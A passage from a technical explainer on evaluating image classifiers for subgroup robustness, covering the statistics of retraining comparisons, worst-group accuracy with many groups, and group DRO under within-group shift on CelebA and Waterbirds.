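The original and retrained models should classify the same examples so that the developer can count the answers that changed. If, out of 1,000 examples, the retrained model gets 30 wrong that the original got right and 20 right that the original got wrong, accuracy falls by one point. The standard error of that change is $\sqrt{30+20}/1000$, or 0.7 points, so the fall could easily be chance. The developer would need a larger sample before deciding that retraining had harmed this group.

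Running the discovery tool again on the retrained model can show how much of the original failure remains. Kim and colleagues did this with group DRO models trained on true labels. On CelebA, B2T no longer found the keyword "man". On Waterbirds, it no longer found "bamboo forest", but the score for "forest" only fell from 2.27 to 1.97 and the score for "woods" from 2.24 to 1.88, and both stayed above the cutoff of 1.0. The retrained model still seems to have some trouble with waterbirds in forests, even though its worst-group accuracy is much higher.

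### When there are many groups

Each new category adds groups, which makes worst-group accuracy harder to interpret. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on every group and each group has 40 test images, the worst measured accuracy will typically be about 85% among four groups and about 75% among 144. The same effect makes the worst of many slices look like a failure.

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) studied larger numbers of groups by repainting photographs in different artistic styles. They combined $K$ classes with $K$ styles to make $K^2$ groups, and increased $K$ from 2 to 12. Each class had one dominant style in training, and every other combination kept only a small fraction of its images. On several datasets, worst-group accuracy fell close to zero as $K$ grew, while average accuracy stayed relatively high.

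With 12 classes and styles, none of the methods without group labels did significantly better than ERM on any of the eight datasets. Mussard and colleagues suggest that more varied training data reduces a model's reliance on style. But their design also weakens the link between style and class as $K$ grows. If each minority group keeps 10% of its images, the dominant style makes up

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1\,(K-1)}$$

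of each class, which is 91% when $K = 2$ and only 48% when $K = 12$. A model has much less to gain from relying on style in the second case, however varied the images are. On the hardest datasets, worst-group accuracy was also so low that it could hardly distinguish the methods.

Subsampling by true group labels performed well across the datasets and often beat group DRO when there were many minority groups. Mussard and colleagues attribute this to group DRO giving too much weight to small or noisy groups. XRM's results favor group DRO over subsampling when the groups are inferred, so no method is clearly best for a developer with many uncertain categories. Training on a few confirmed categories avoids much of this problem.

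The number of groups also affects how to choose settings. Mussard and colleagues propose choosing them by average accuracy on the $M$ worst validation groups instead of accuracy on the single worst. On a texture dataset, choosing by the three worst groups raised subsampling's worst-group test accuracy when $K$ was 4 or more. With eight classes and styles, even choosing by overall average accuracy did slightly better than choosing by the single worst group. A developer who tracks many slices should therefore tune on several of the worst ones together.

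### When a group changes after training

A retrained model can pass every test and still fail later because the group itself has changed. Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that the examples within a group stay similar. Jo and colleagues tested this assumption by changing only the smallest group between training and test. On CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training set and all wore glasses in the test set. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. On coloured digits, they rotated the smallest group's images by 90 degrees at test time.

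The next table shows worst-group accuracy with true group labels. The hierarchical method is their own.

| Dataset | Group DRO: original / changed | Last-layer retraining: original / changed | Hierarchical method: original / changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% / 65.9% | 59.8% / 28.0% | 73.6% / 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% / 91.7% | 90.2% / 89.2% | 90.8% / 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% / 59.8% | 80.7% / 50.3% | 90.4% / 72.1% |

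Group DRO loses 29.5 points on CelebA, while its average accuracy stays at about 92%. The small rise on Waterbirds is misleading, because the original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With corrected labels, group DRO reaches 94.1% on the original test, so the change of species lowers its score by 2.4 points.

Part of the loss on CelebA may come from the test images instead of the missing training examples. Blond men with glasses could be harder for any model to classify, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on them. AGRO also found that a CelebA classifier often failed on blond people with sunglasses, even though no one had removed such images from its training data.

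The hierarchical method assumes that the features of a group's future examples may differ slightly from those in training. It minimizes

$$\max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \;\; \max_{\lVert z' - z(x_i)\rVert \,\le\, \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell\big(h(z'), y_i\big),$$

where $z(x_i)$ are the network's penultimate features, $h$ is the last layer and $\epsilon$ is a setting. For each example, training moves the features a short way in the direction that raises the loss and then uses the moved features in group DRO. Smaller groups get a larger radius, because a few examples are less likely to represent the whole group.

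Jo and colleagues report that their method scores 12.3 points higher than group DRO on the changed CelebA test, but it still scores 18 points lower there than on the original test. A developer who knows how the category varies can address the problem more directly by collecting training and test examples that cover the variation, such as blond men with and without glasses.
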